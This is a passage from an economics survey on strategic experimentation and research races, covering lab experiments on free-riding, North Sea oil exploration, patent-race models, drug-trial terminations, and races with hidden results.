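Some of this may not have been free-riding as the theory describes it, because the students also held back when the risky option seemed more likely to be good and each of them should have chosen it whatever the others did. In those cases, pairs who could learn from each other chose it 68% of the time, compared with 90% in the control groups. The gap between groups who could learn from each other and control groups was significantly wider where the theory predicts free-riding, but only for pairs.

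Students who could learn from each other also tended to take turns. In pairs, exactly one student was using the risky option 63% of the time before the first success, compared with 20% in the control groups. The equilibria based on the current belief predict this difference. It should not have appeared if students had reached the best equilibrium, in which threats keep everybody using the risky option until the lone player's cut-off.

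Students clearly held back, but the stakes were modest. By Hoelzemann and Klein's calculations, a lone player should expect about 1,621 points per game and each member of a cooperating pair about 1,715. Equilibria in which players take turns give about 1,690, so a pair that free-rides in this way still gets over 70% of the possible gain from cooperating. The example in the previous section gave a similar result for projects that look promising at the start.

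Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016), in *Strategic experimentation in the lab*, designed a game that made it clear who should experiment first. It had two players and two periods, and one player had less to lose by trying the risky option. Subjects still free-rode and experimented less than the theory predicted. But Hoelzemann and Klein point out that subjects weren't told how likely the risky option was to be good, so pessimism or a dislike of unknown odds could explain part of the shortfall.

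*How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) reported very different results. In Amsterdam, 384 students played 30 rounds, each with a newly assigned partner. In each of a round's two stages, they decided how much of a €2 budget to invest. Some pairs worked on one joint project, which had a 50% chance of being good. If it was good, the chance of a breakthrough equaled the average share of their budgets that the two partners invested, so a breakthrough was certain if both invested everything. It paid each partner €13, no matter whose investment had produced it.

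This design gives students two reasons to invest less. They can profit from a partner's investment without paying for it, and they may want to avoid discouraging the partner. If both invest heavily in the first stage and fail, the project is probably bad, and the partner will invest less in the second. When partners can see each other's investment, each should therefore invest little at first so that a failure is weaker evidence against the project. In equilibrium, students should invest 10% in the first stage if their partner can see it and 34% if not, although 100% would be best for the pair.

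| First-stage investment | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project, partner can see it | 10% | 71% |
| Joint project, partner can't see it | 34% | 61% |
| Separate projects, partner can see it | 50% | 57% |
| Separate projects, partner can't see it | 47% | 50% |

Students behaved roughly as predicted in separate projects, where one partner's failure revealed nothing about the other's chances. In joint projects, they invested far more than predicted. They also invested more when their partner could see it, although the evidence for this effect in joint projects is borderline (p = 0.058).

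Brütt asked the students about their beliefs to find out why. They became more pessimistic when a high investment failed, though by less than Bayes' rule requires, and they invested less in the second stage as a result. They expected a failed investment to discourage their partners in the same way, but they didn't hold back to prevent this.

Brütt favors the explanation that students led by example and created a norm of high investment. Investments varied less when partners could see them, and students invested more after seeing high investments in earlier rounds. This evidence is indirect, since Brütt didn't measure norms. Short-sightedness may also have contributed. A student who ignored the second stage would have invested 81%, and the observed 71% is between that and the equilibrium.

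The experiments' results probably differ mainly because of who received the money. In Sydney, a success paid only the student who had it, and the others gained only information. In Amsterdam, it paid both partners, so investing was also generous, and people often contribute more to a shared fund than their own interest justifies. The simpler two-stage format is a less likely explanation, because Boyce and colleagues also used two periods, but without shared payoffs, and found too little experimentation.

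Part of the contrast arises because Hoelzemann and Klein compared their groups with students who couldn't learn from each other, whereas Brütt used the equilibrium as the benchmark. In pairs, the Sydney students chose the risky option 59% of the time, close to the equilibrium prediction of 60% or 61%. Kwon (2020), as summarised by Brütt, found, however, that even when information was the main concern, groups kept experimenting at more pessimistic beliefs than the theory predicts.

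Competing companies are more like the Sydney students, since they earn nothing from a rival's success. Brütt's results are better evidence about colleagues inside one company or partners in a joint venture. Neither experiment tests the encouragement effect, because a single success settled the question in both. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest repeating their experiment with inconclusive successes to look for the effect.

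### What oil companies did

Unlike laboratory subjects, who play for a few minutes and a few dollars, oil companies decide over years whether to drill wells that cost tens of millions of dollars. Their neighbours' results help them decide. Hendricks and Porter (1996) studied exploration in the Gulf of Mexico, where companies lose their drilling rights if they wait too long, and found that the probability of drilling rises sharply when a licence is about to expire.

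Free-riding would produce this pattern, as in the example of the two drillers, who both drill in the last year if neither has drilled earlier. But the timing alone isn't enough to establish free-riding, because a company with no neighbours might also delay until the deadline, perhaps because it hopes for a higher oil price.

Hodgson tries to separate them with the North Sea data. Companies there could do little drilling and still keep the blocks the government licensed to them. A company could keep a well's results confidential for about five years, though news could leak through shared contractors and employees or visible activity around a successful well.

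After a successful well, both the company that drilled it and its neighbours became more likely to explore nearby, and after a dry one they became less likely to. Companies responded 20% to 50% as strongly to another company's well as to their own. From such differences, Hodgson estimates that companies behaved as if they learned 64% of their rivals' results before publication.

The companies also seem to have waited for each other to explore. A company was more likely to explore a block if it held a larger share of the licensed blocks around it, and less likely to explore after the government gave nearby blocks to rivals. A company surrounded by its own blocks gets most of the benefit of what it learns and has few neighbours to wait for.

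To measure the cost of waiting, Hodgson built a model of the companies' decisions and simulated their behavior under different conditions. In one simulation, companies believed that no rival would drill another well and that no hidden results would come out. They still received their rivals' results, but no longer expected them, so they had no reason to wait. Exploration took place about a year and a half earlier. The number of exploration wells rose by only 8%, but the number of blocks where companies went on to produce oil rose by almost 70%. Total surplus, which is the value of the oil minus the costs of finding and producing it, rose by 52%, from $42 billion to $65 billion. If later income counts for less, as it does for investors, the gain was 73%.

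Another simulation let companies see all of each other's results immediately, while they kept drilling as if they expected to see only 64%. Surplus rose by 24%, because companies stopped exploring areas that others already knew to be poor. They needed about 42 exploration wells for each block they developed, down from 47.

A government could not count on either gain, because Hodgson gives the companies mistaken expectations in both simulations to isolate one effect at a time. If companies knew that they would see every result, they would have more reason to wait. Hodgson's estimates of what would happen then are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear whether more openness would help on balance. In one simulation where companies expect full sharing, discounted surplus falls about 12% below its actual level. In another, where the government abolishes the confidentiality period, it rises by 28%.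 Extending the period to seven and a half years would also raise surplus, by discouraging companies from waiting.

The figure of 52% also depends on the model, in which companies develop fewer blocks than they did in reality, so it is better evidence that free-riding was costly than a precise measure of the cost. Still, free-riding seems to have done far more harm in the North Sea than in the simple examples, where companies with a promising project lose little by watching each other. One reason may be that an oil company needs many wells to learn whether a block is worth developing. Only about one exploration well in five found oil, so companies had repeated opportunities to wait for another company's result.

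### From oil fields to research projects

In an oil field, as in a research project, companies learn through a series of expensive tests, and each test guides the next. Failures are informative, and companies see only some of their rivals' results. Hodgson argues that patents and rules on publishing clinical trial data involve the same conflict between discouraging free-riding and avoiding duplicated work.

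In oil exploration, it is unusually easy to judge how relevant one company's results are to another, because relevance declines with distance. AI researchers have no such measure, and they may not know whether a rival failed because of a bad idea or poor execution. Hydraulic fracturing, in which drillers inject fluid to crack open the rock, is more like research because the companies are learning about a technique. Steck (2018), whom Hodgson cites, found significant free-riding among companies that were learning which inputs worked best. But Covert (2015) found that companies did little deliberate experimenting with fracturing methods.

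The most important difference is that waiting is riskier for a research laboratory than for an oil company with a North Sea licence. The licence protects the company's claim to the oil under its own blocks, so the company can wait for years and still use what its neighbours' wells reveal. If a laboratory waits for a rival's result, the rival may patent the discovery or win over the customers first.

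## When only the winner gets the prize

In the early economic models of patent races, firms know that the invention is possible and are uncertain only about who will make it first, so a rival's progress is always bad news. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can lead a rival to drop out if the rival has no way of overtaking. When research has several stages, the firm that is behind may be able to overtake, and the race can continue.

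### Behind in the race, but surer of the project

Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991) drops the assumption that firms know how hard the project is, as measured by its breakthrough rate, or hazard rate. A rival's success at an intermediate stage then affects firms in two ways. It gives them reason to think the project is easier than they feared, a reaction Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?", but it also makes them less likely to win because the rival is now ahead.

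A simple example shows how either effect can dominate. Suppose companies A and B each need two equally hard breakthroughs, in sequence. Before either makes a breakthrough, each has a 50% chance of winning if the project is feasible. Then B makes its first breakthrough. To win, A must now make its first breakthrough before B makes its second, which happens half the time, and then win an even race for the final breakthrough. A's chance of winning is therefore 25%.

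But A now knows that the project is feasible. If A had thought this 80% likely, its overall chance of winning has fallen from 40% to 25%. If A had thought it only 20% likely, its chance has risen from 10% to 25%. B's success helps A whenever A's earlier estimate was below 50%.

In a longer race, a single breakthrough matters less. If each company needs three, A still has a 31% chance of winning after B's first, so B's success improves A's prospects if A had previously put the probability of feasibility below about 63%. Each later breakthrough by B makes A less likely to win, and A learns nothing new about feasibility from it if the first has already settled that question. B's second lowers A's chance to 12.5%.

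According to Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, the follower in Choi's model can speed up after a rival's success, whereas in older models it slowed down or quit. Choi also suggests that the model may explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation. Announcing an intermediate success may revive rivals' efforts, so a firm can have a reason to withhold the result.

### Effort when nobody succeeds

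In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms choose how hard to work as well as whether to work at all. As time passes without a success, they grow more pessimistic, reduce their effort and may leave the race. Research in this model has a fixed running cost, and Hussain points out that without it the firms would never quit entirely.

Adding competitors has two opposite effects. At any given belief, a firm usually works harder when it has more rivals, because it is more likely to lose the prize by going slowly. But more rivals also mean more failures to learn from, so beliefs fall faster.

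Hussain's version has an exact solution, in which each firm's effort equals its belief that the project is feasible multiplied by the effort it would make if it knew that. Suppose the firms start with a belief of 50% and don't discount the future. By Hussain's formula, each firm in a race of four initially puts in 29% more effort than each firm in a race of two. Effort per firm is the same in both races once the four firms' belief has fallen to about 33%, by which time the two firms' belief has fallen only to 42%. At that point the four together still do more research, but from then on each of them works less than each of the two.

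An observer therefore can't tell how hard each competitor is working from the number of competitors alone, because effort also depends on how long the race has been running. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (Balmaceda, 2025) also finds that competition generally leads firms to spend more time on research. Whether it makes a successful innovation more likely depends partly on how competition changes the value of the innovation.

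### A race with two stages

Dosis and Muthoo combine the race and the learning problem in one model simple enough to solve step by step. Two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage. The first to complete both gets a patent worth v, and the other gets nothing. A month of full-time work costs a firm c and, if the project is feasible, completes its current stage with probability h. If the project is infeasible, neither firm ever succeeds. (Dosis and Muthoo use periods, which can have any length, rather than months.) The firms see each other's actions and results and don't discount the future.

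The firms can also stop and start again whenever they like. In Choi's model a firm that leaves can't return, and much of what is new in Dosis and Muthoo's results comes from removing this restriction.

Suppose a month's work costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of completing a stage. Each stage then takes one firm ten months and costs $10 million on average. Even a firm with no rival that was sure the project was feasible would need a prize of at least $20 million to make the two stages worthwhile.

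It is easiest to work backwards from the end. If both firms have reached development, they are in an even race and each wins half the time. The chance that at least one of them finishes in a given month is h(2 − h), or 19%, so the race lasts 5.3 months on average. Each firm's position is worth

V(even) = v/2 − c ÷ (h(2 − h))

Now suppose only one firm, the leader, has completed the research stage. The other, the laggard, knows that the project is feasible but still has to catch up. A month of its work is useful only if it succeeds and the leader doesn't finish in the same month, which has probability h(1 − h). The laggard is then in an even race. It should therefore stay in if h(1 − h) × V(even) is at least c, which gives

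v ≥ 2c ÷ (h(2 − h)) + 2c ÷ (h(1 − h))

The first term is the prize that would make an even race just worth running. The second covers the cost of catching up, and it includes a factor of 2 because the laggard wins only half of the even races it reaches. In the example, the terms are $10.5 million and $22.2 million, so the laggard stays in if the prize is at least $32.7 million. Below that, the competition effect dominates and the laggard leaves, even though it has just learned that the project works.

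When h is small, the condition is close to v ≥ 3c/h, or three times the average cost of a stage. A firm needs a prize of at least twice that cost to start, so a rival's first success ends the competition only in the fairly narrow range between about two and three times the cost. The condition is this mild because the laggard pays month by month, so if the leader wins soon, the laggard also stops spending soon.

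The condition on the prize becomes much stricter when firms can finish a stage almost at once. If a firm has a 50% chance of finishing a stage in a month, the prize must be 5.3 times the average cost of a stage. If the chance is 90%, the prize must be about 22 times that cost. When stages are this quick, the leader will probably win before the laggard can benefit from catching up.

### Why a larger prize can reduce research

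The leader would rather be alone. With a prize just under $32.7 million, the laggard leaves and the leader's position is worth v − c/h, or $22.7 million. With a prize just over $32.7 million, the laggard stays, and the leader's position is worth

V(ahead) = (hv + h(1 − h) × V(even) − c) ÷ (h(2 − h))

which comes to only $17.2 million. The laggard gains almost nothing from staying, since at this prize it only just breaks even. The $5.5 million that the leader loses goes on the laggard's attempt to repeat research that the leader has already done.

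This affects how long the firms are willing to search in the first place. Before either has succeeded, a firm working alone will try for another month as long as its belief p, multiplied by the chance of success h and by the value of being ahead, covers the cost c. The cut-off belief is therefore

p = c ÷ (h × V(ahead))

A fall in V(ahead) raises the cut-off, so the firms give up sooner. In the example, the cut-off jumps from 44% to 58% as the prize passes $32.7 million, and returns to 44% only when the prize reaches about $40 million. The last column of the table gives the belief at which the firms would stop if they were maximising the value of the prize minus the total cost of research.

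| Prize, $ million | Does the laggard stay in? | Belief at which research stops | Best belief at which to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | no | 67% | 67% |
| 30 | no | 50% | 50% |
| 32.7 | no | 44% | 44% |
| 33 | yes | 57% | 43% |
| 40 | yes | 44% | 33% |
| 100 | yes | 15% | 11% |
| 1,000 | yes | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Suppose both firms put the chance of feasibility at 50% and the prize is $35 million. Their cut-off is 53%, so neither does any research. If a recession reduces the prize to $32 million, the cut-off falls to 45% and research starts, because each firm now knows that if it succeeds first, the other will stay away.

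This reverses the encouragement effect. A rival who returns to the project now competes with the pioneer instead of helping it, using the pioneer's own proof that the project is feasible.

The paradox depends on the laggard being free to return, and in the example it occurs only for prizes between $32.7 million and $40 million. Outside that range, a larger prize means more research. I would not look for the paradox in a market where estimates of the prize differ by a factor of ten.

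### Too much research or too little

With no discounting, two firms should never work at the same time, because nothing is lost by letting one work alone for longer. By that standard, a race always wastes some effort, and most of the waste comes from the laggard. Two firms in an even development race spend $10.5 million between them on average, only slightly more than the $10 million one firm would spend alone, because working in parallel ends the race sooner. A laggard trying to catch up adds $5.5 million to the total, whatever the size of the prize.

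The firms can also do too little research at the start. If the prize is below $32.7 million, they stop when their belief that the project is feasible falls to the best stopping point, because whoever succeeds first will keep the whole gain. If the prize is larger, the first to succeed bears the cost of the last experiments but shares the gain with a rival who resumes research, so both firms stop too soon. With a prize of $40 million and a starting belief of 50%, they would abandon a feasible project roughly 78% of the time, compared with 50% if they stopped at the best point. With a prize of $1 billion, the figures are 1.3% and 1.0%.

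Dosis and Muthoo attribute the shortfall to free-riding. In their equilibrium, the firms work only part time when their belief is just above the cut-off. Their formula for part-time effort omits what a firm could still earn later if both fail this month, so the cut-offs are more reliable than the formula.

Two of their assumptions affect the conclusion about waste. Dosis and Muthoo acknowledge that an impatient society may want both firms working at once. Their calculation also counts only the winner's profit, v, and ignores any benefit to customers beyond what they pay, which would justify more research. Other models also give mixed answers. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) finds that society is sometimes better off assigning a project to a single firm. In Das and Klein's patent race, where firms choose between a traditional and an innovative method,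 competitors make the same choices as a cartel only if they are equally good at exploiting the innovative method. Moscarini and Squintani find that when firms have private information, the more pessimistic ones leave too early.

### What drug companies do when a rival fails

Drug development is a good place to look for both effects, because companies have to announce their trials and usually announce when they end a project. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) follows 10,639 projects, each one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, and about 16% of the drugs that enter it reach approval.

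When a rival ends a project, the remaining companies have one fewer competitor, but they may also learn that the approach doesn't work. Krieger separated these two effects by sorting rivals by whether they were treating the same disease and whether their drug acted on the same biological target in the same way. Companies learn only about the science when the failed drug had the same mechanism as theirs but treated a different disease, while a failure in the same disease with a different mechanism mostly means less competition.

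Krieger then compared the rate at which companies ended projects in the two quarters after a rival's failure with the rate for projects of the same age and in the same disease area where there had been no such news.

| What the rival's failed project had in common | Change in the rate of ending projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same mechanism | up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | up 17% |
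| Same disease, different mechanism | no significant change |

Companies were more than twice as likely to stop after a close rival failed, though they should have been most eager to continue then if competition were their main concern. In the spring of 2018, for example, after a cancer drug made by Incyte failed, NewLink Genetics halted a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited Incyte's result. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

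The 109% increase is from a low base, since companies ended 1.2% of their running projects in an average quarter. Even after a close rival's failure, they continued the great majority. Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning, companies would have ended 129 fewer projects out of about 2,550, and that this learning led them to move more than $2 billion of research money elsewhere.

Competition did matter in diseases with few rival projects. There, companies were significantly less likely to abandon their own projects after a competitor's project with a different mechanism failed. Having one less rival matters much more to a company that might end up with the market to itself than to one with twenty competitors.

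The most serious objection to these results is that similar drugs may fail at about the same time for the same reason, without any company learning from another. But Krieger found that companies didn't end more projects in the months before the rival's announcement. The results were also much the same among projects in their first year and a half of phase II, most of which can't have finished their own trials, since the median trial takes two and a half years. And they held when Krieger left out projects whose own trials were about to end. Shared causes of failure are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though companies see interim data that Krieger could not.

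Learning also depended on how much a company already knew. Companies with projects in phase III, the last and largest round of trials, showed no reaction to rivals' failures in phase II. By then a company has better evidence from its own patients than it can get from a rival at an earlier stage.

Krieger studied only failures, because companies tend to reveal good results over several announcements. So the study tests Choi's reasoning in reverse. Several drugs can also share a market, which makes the competition effect weaker than in a race with a single prize.

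*Rival Signals and Project Selection* (Markou, Kavadias and Oraiopoulos, 2023) is closer to the original question because it looks at rivals that are making progress. It examines how the 15 largest drug companies decided, between 1999 and 2016, which drugs to move from the laboratory into human trials. A company was less likely to advance a drug when rivals had early-stage projects for the same market, and more likely when rivals had late-stage ones.

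If only the race mattered, a late-stage rival should be more discouraging than an early-stage one, because it is further ahead. But a late-stage project has also passed more tests, so it is better evidence that the disease is treatable. An early-stage project shows mainly that somebody else is interested. The study finds associations, and some of them could arise because the same scientific discovery encouraged everybody. Markou and colleagues also report that companies chose more successful drugs when they used information from rivals, but only once the rivals had resolved enough of the uncertainty.

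### The rush into superconductivity

The rush into high-temperature superconductors followed the replication of Bednorz and Müller's result, not its announcement. Their paper received no citations for the rest of 1986 and more than 1,000 in 1987, according to Garisto (2023). Rowell (1991) recalls in *High-Temperature Superconductivity* that in early December 1986, experimenters from the University of Tokyo told a conference in Boston that they had confirmed the result. The material was easy to make, so other laboratories could check the result for themselves.

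*Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, in *Physics Today*, reported that more than a thousand physicists crowded outside a conference session on the new superconductors at the New York Hilton on 18 March 1987. *Soviets Sprinting To Apply Superconductivity Concepts*, in *The Scientist*, reported that superconductivity became the top priority of a great many Soviet laboratories.

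Laggards did well in this race. Bell Labs, Argonne National Laboratory and IBM, where Bednorz and Müller worked, were among the leaders in the field. But the material that superconducts at 93 kelvin came from a small team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, working with Paul Chu of the University of Houston. The American Physical Society's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* calls the collaboration "at best a long shot" and describes its equipment as poorly suited to the measurement.

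The race was hardly winner-takes-all, however. Bednorz and Müller got the Nobel Prize 19 months after submitting their paper, but others could still find better materials, file patents and work out explanations. When a first success leaves rivals so much to gain, little offsets the information effect.

In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced energy by cold fusion, meaning fusion at room temperature. Hussain writes that they went public without verifying their first experiment because they feared that an Italian team would beat them. Most of the many laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and research dwindled. Firms in Dosis and Muthoo's model don't face this problem because every success is real. In an actual race, the pressure to be first can make a rival's announcement less trustworthy, so competitors do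 well to wait for a replication if they can get one quickly.

### When the prize is very large

Suppose a developer in the example thinks the prize is worth $1 billion, or 100 times the average cost of a stage. A rival's first success will never drive it out, because the prize is far above the $32.7 million needed to keep a laggard in the race. Starting from a belief of 50%, two such firms would also continue through 21 months without a success, whereas with a prize of $40 million they would stop after about two months.

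Waiting for the rival's result is a poor plan. At a belief of 50%, a firm's position is worth about $230 million if it races from the start, but only about $113 million if it lets its rival do the research stage alone and joins in after a success. Waiting saves the firm a few million dollars on research, but it gives up the chance to lead, and a leader's position is worth $755 million compared with $229 million for a laggard's. Free-riding was tempting in the basic model because a rival's success did the firm no harm.

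Whether a rival's success is good news for such a developer depends on what the developer believed beforehand. The next table covers the case where both firms work full time until they reach the cut-off.

| Belief before the rival's success | Value of the firm's position before, $ million | Value after, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81 | 229 |
| 50% | 230 | 229 |
| 80% | 383 | 229 |

The dividing line is again at about 50%. But all three firms work full time both before and after the news, so an outsider watching their effort would see no reaction. In this model, the visible response to a breakthrough comes from firms that had stayed out because they thought success very unlikely or the prize too small. A firm that was already convinced may show no reaction even if the news has halved the value of its position.

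Whether a laggard should stay in the race depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of winning it. A prize of $1 trillion would not keep a laggard in the race if each stage cost $400 billion on average. The decision also depends on when the money has to be spent. The laggard in the example has about a 24% chance of winning, so if it had to pay in advance, it should pay no more than $237 million for a chance at $1 billion. It could lose the whole sum in the first month. A developer that must build its laboratories and computers before it can start catching up is closer to this case than to the one Dosis and Muthoo analyse.

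The prize in these calculations is also the developer's own estimate. A firm that mistakes a $25 million prize for a $1 billion one will keep going at a belief of 2%, when it should have stopped at 67%. Neither its own failures nor its rival's will correct the mistake, because they are evidence only about feasibility.

Dosis and Muthoo note that when the prize is too small to keep a trailing rival in the race, the leader wants to announce its success at once so that the rival gives up. When the prize is large, the leader has a strong motive to hide its success. With $1 billion at stake, its position is worth $755 million if the rival keeps racing and $990 million if the rival gives up, which the rival may eventually do if it sees only failures.

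## When results are hidden and must be inferred

A company can hide its results more easily than the fact that it is still working. Rivals can see whom it hires, roughly what it spends and whether it has given up, so they try to infer the results from its conduct. Sometimes that conduct is meant to mislead them. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and published one of his old papers every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, use this story to show how competition for a prize encourages secrecy.

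In the basic model, everyone sees every result, so a rival's decision to continue reveals nothing new. That decision is informative when the rival has evidence that others can't see.

### What a rival's persistence reveals

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) analyses a race in which two firms compete for a single prize. Before the race, each firm gets private evidence about how promising the project is. After that, it sees only whether anybody has won and whether its rival is still in the race. Staying costs money, and a firm that leaves can't return.

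A firm with poor evidence would leave early, so the longer a rival stays, the better its evidence must have been. Each firm therefore treats the other's persistence as good news, and two firms with weak evidence may each stay because the other does.

Moscarini and Squintani work out one case with exact formulas. Suppose that staying in the race costs $1 million a month and the prize is worth $5 million. Each firm has privately run a pilot study, which tends to take longer if the project is less promising. With one choice of starting beliefs, a firm that knew the length of both pilots would estimate its own rate of success per month as

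3 ÷ (2 + length of both pilots + months of work by both firms)

The firm needs a rate of at least 0.2 to cover its costs, so it should quit when the sum in brackets reaches 15.

Suppose A's pilot takes 4 months and B's takes 4.2 months. If the firms shared this information, both would quit after 2.4 months. But A knows only that B hasn't left, and after 3.5 months A's estimate is still 0.203. When B then quits, A can infer from the timing how long B's pilot took, because in equilibrium each pilot length leads to a different quitting time. A's estimate drops to 0.17, and A quits immediately, wishing it had left more than a month earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

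A firm can also regret leaving too early. If A's pilot had taken only one month and B's four, B would have quit after 3.7 months and then seen A carry on. If B had known about A's pilot, it would have stayed until the end of the fourth month.

A rival that never enters the race is a worse sign than one that enters and then leaves. In this example, a firm whose pilot took four months would start the project if it had no rival to watch. If it had a rival that declined to enter, the firm would stay out too, even if its own pilot had gone as well as possible. Moscarini and Squintani remark that firms in real research races often enter only because a competitor has.

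Based on the model, outsiders may be able to detect private information from the timing of firms' departures. When firms share all their evidence, the one with higher costs or a smaller prize leaves first. If firms that differ in these ways leave at almost the same moment, one has probably learned something from the other's departure.

Moscarini and Squintani give the example of fifth-generation computers, which were meant to run large numbers of processors in parallel. In the mid-1980s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, an American research consortium, Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme all pursued them. All four gave up in the early 1990s, after the few machines they produced failed commercially.

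This example fits the theory only loosely. Everyone could see that the machines weren't selling, so the teams may have stopped for the same public reason without learning anything from each other. To establish a survivor's curse, we would need evidence that one team's departure changed the other teams' minds.

*Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) mentions a case where the order of events is clearer. Around 2006, Sony and a joint venture between Canon and Toshiba were the main competitors in developing emission displays, a new kind of television screen. Sony publicly abandoned the technology in 2009, and the others soon did the same. But 2009 was also a recession year, which gave all of them a reason to cut doubtful projects.

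### Why the less informed firm can win more often

Awaya and Krishna study a race between an established firm and a startup that are identical except that the established firm has better evidence. In equilibrium, the startup wins more often.

Suppose both firms initially put the chance that a project is feasible at 50%. The established firm's evidence is correct 90% of the time and the startup's 60% of the time. If the project is feasible, a firm working on it has a breakthrough every ten years on average. Research is worth its cost only while a firm puts the chance of feasibility at 12% or more. The next table gives the belief of somebody who knew both firms' evidence.

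| Established firm's evidence | Startup's evidence | Belief that the project is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 93% |
| good | bad | 86% |
| bad | good | 14% |
| bad | bad | 7% |

An established firm with bad evidence has a belief of 10%, so it leaves at once. It could stay to find out what the startup knows, but even good news would raise its belief only to 14%, and would come too late to justify the wait. The startup can learn much more from the established firm's decision, since its belief would rise from 60% to 93% if the established firm stayed and fall to 14% if it left.

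If the established firm leaves and the startup's evidence is good, the startup carries on alone for about two years. In the other three cases the firms leave together and have equal chances of winning, so overall the startup wins more often.

The advantage is small in this example. When a project is feasible, there is a 6% chance that the established firm's evidence is bad and the startup's is good. The startup then has an 18% chance of succeeding before it gives up. The startup therefore wins about one more of every ninety feasible projects than its rival.

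Awaya and Krishna show that each firm's expected profit rises with the quality of its own evidence. The established firm, though better informed, falls behind because it has less reason to learn from its rival. If the firms can't see each other leave, neither can learn from the other, and the better-informed firm earns more.

The startup in the example has taken the other company's departure into account and correctly calculated that a 14% chance is enough to continue. An outsider might still call it overconfident, since a better-informed company has dropped the project.

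Startups also have less existing income to lose, which gives them more reason to experiment, as in the basic model. Arrow described this effect in 1962. Only one of the 17 disk-drive firms active in 1976 survived until 1995, and Igami (2017), whom Awaya and Krishna cite, estimated that Arrow's effect explains about 60% of the turnover in one generation of drives. Awaya and Krishna exclude this effect from their model by giving both firms the same prize, so the advantage they describe would add to it.

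### Dead ends that nobody announces

In the race models discussed so far, firms only grow more pessimistic as time passes. Akcigit and Liu suppose that research can also produce a definite negative result, such as proof that a compound is toxic. A firm that finds such a dead end switches to a safer project with a smaller prize. Successes become public, but the firm keeps the dead end secret, because a rival that learned of it would also switch and compete for the smaller prize.

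Silence from a rival is therefore ambiguous. Suppose B makes discoveries at rate λ, whether the project turns out to be good or bad. If it is good, the chance that A hears nothing from B for a time t is e^(−λt). If it is bad, A also hears nothing when B has found the dead end but hasn't yet finished the safer project, so the chance is e^(−λt)(1 + λt). Starting from a belief of p, A's belief after hearing nothing for a time t is, by Bayes' rule,

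p ÷ (1 + (1 − p)λt)

Akcigit and Liu apply this to a numerical example based on the drug industry. The initial belief that the risky project can succeed is 17%, and the faster of the two firms has a 6.5% chance of making a discovery in a given month. After three years of silence, the slower firm's belief has fallen to about 6%, and it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival has already found the project to be a dead end. It then gives up on the project.

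If the firms shared their results, a period without news would not change their beliefs, because good and bad discoveries arrive at the same rate in this model. The slower firm loses confidence only because it suspects that its rival is hiding a failure.

Secrecy wastes research in two ways. A firm may continue with a project that its rival knows to be worthless, and the slower firm may abandon a good project because it misinterprets its rival's silence. In the example, the firms spend a combined 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they cooperated. The cost per drug rises from $382 million to $499 million. These figures come from a simulation, so they only show how large the problem could be.

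Almost all of the lost value comes from firms repeating each other's dead ends, and the loss barely depends on how much they gain from secrecy. Even if the safer project would bring in only $1 more than it costs, the firms would still keep quiet, which would destroy $19.3 million of value, or 12% of what they could achieve together.

The same calculation implies that a very small reward would solve the problem. Akcigit and Liu design a scheme in which a firm that reports a dead end receives a payment from its rival. When $1 is at stake, payments of 50 cents to one firm and 20 cents to the other are enough. But the scheme requires proof that the dead end is real, and a convincing report might reveal methods that the rival could use elsewhere. The firm could lose far more from that than from competition over the safer project.

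The drug companies Krieger studied reacted to rivals' failures because they could see them. Companies probably duplicate each other's work more in the laboratory, before they have to announce any trials.

### Effort as a sign of optimism

Secrecy about evidence can also lead to more research. In *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016), two players see each other's effort and results, as in the basic model, but one also has private evidence from the start. The informed player is an optimist if this evidence is good and a pessimist if it is bad. The other player can't tell which, so they watch how hard the informed player works.

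Suppose the uninformed player thinks the informed player is equally likely to be an optimist, who puts the chance of feasibility at 60%, or a pessimist, who puts it at 10%. The uninformed player's own belief is then 35%. If the project is feasible, a year of work by both players has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough. A year without one lowers an optimist's belief to 55% and a pessimist's to 8%. But if a pessimist had a 50% chance of stopping by the end of the year, the informed player's continued effort is evidence that they are an optimist, and the uninformed player's belief rises to 38%.

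A pessimist has a reason to keep working because its effort persuades the uninformed player to work too, and any breakthrough would benefit both. Dong constructs an equilibrium in which a pessimist sometimes imitates an optimist and sometimes gives up. The longer the informed player continues, the more likely it is to be an optimist, so the uninformed player gradually works harder. By contrast, free-riding players in the basic model work less as failures accumulate.

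If the private evidence is accurate enough, the two players are better off in total when only one of them has it. The uninformed player would even refuse to look at it. If both players knew the evidence was discouraging, the informed player would have no reason to keep experimenting to encourage the other, and both would stop.

The argument relies on the players wanting to encourage each other, as colleagues or alliance partners might. In a race for a single prize, an informed firm would rather hide its optimism, like a firm in Choi's model that keeps quiet about an intermediate success.

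### Whether secrecy prolongs the search

Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether players experiment more when their results are hidden. Renault and colleagues find that hiding results never reduces experimentation and sometimes increases it. *The effects of rivalry on scientific progress under public vs private learning* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2023) identifies conditions under which players experiment more when results are public.

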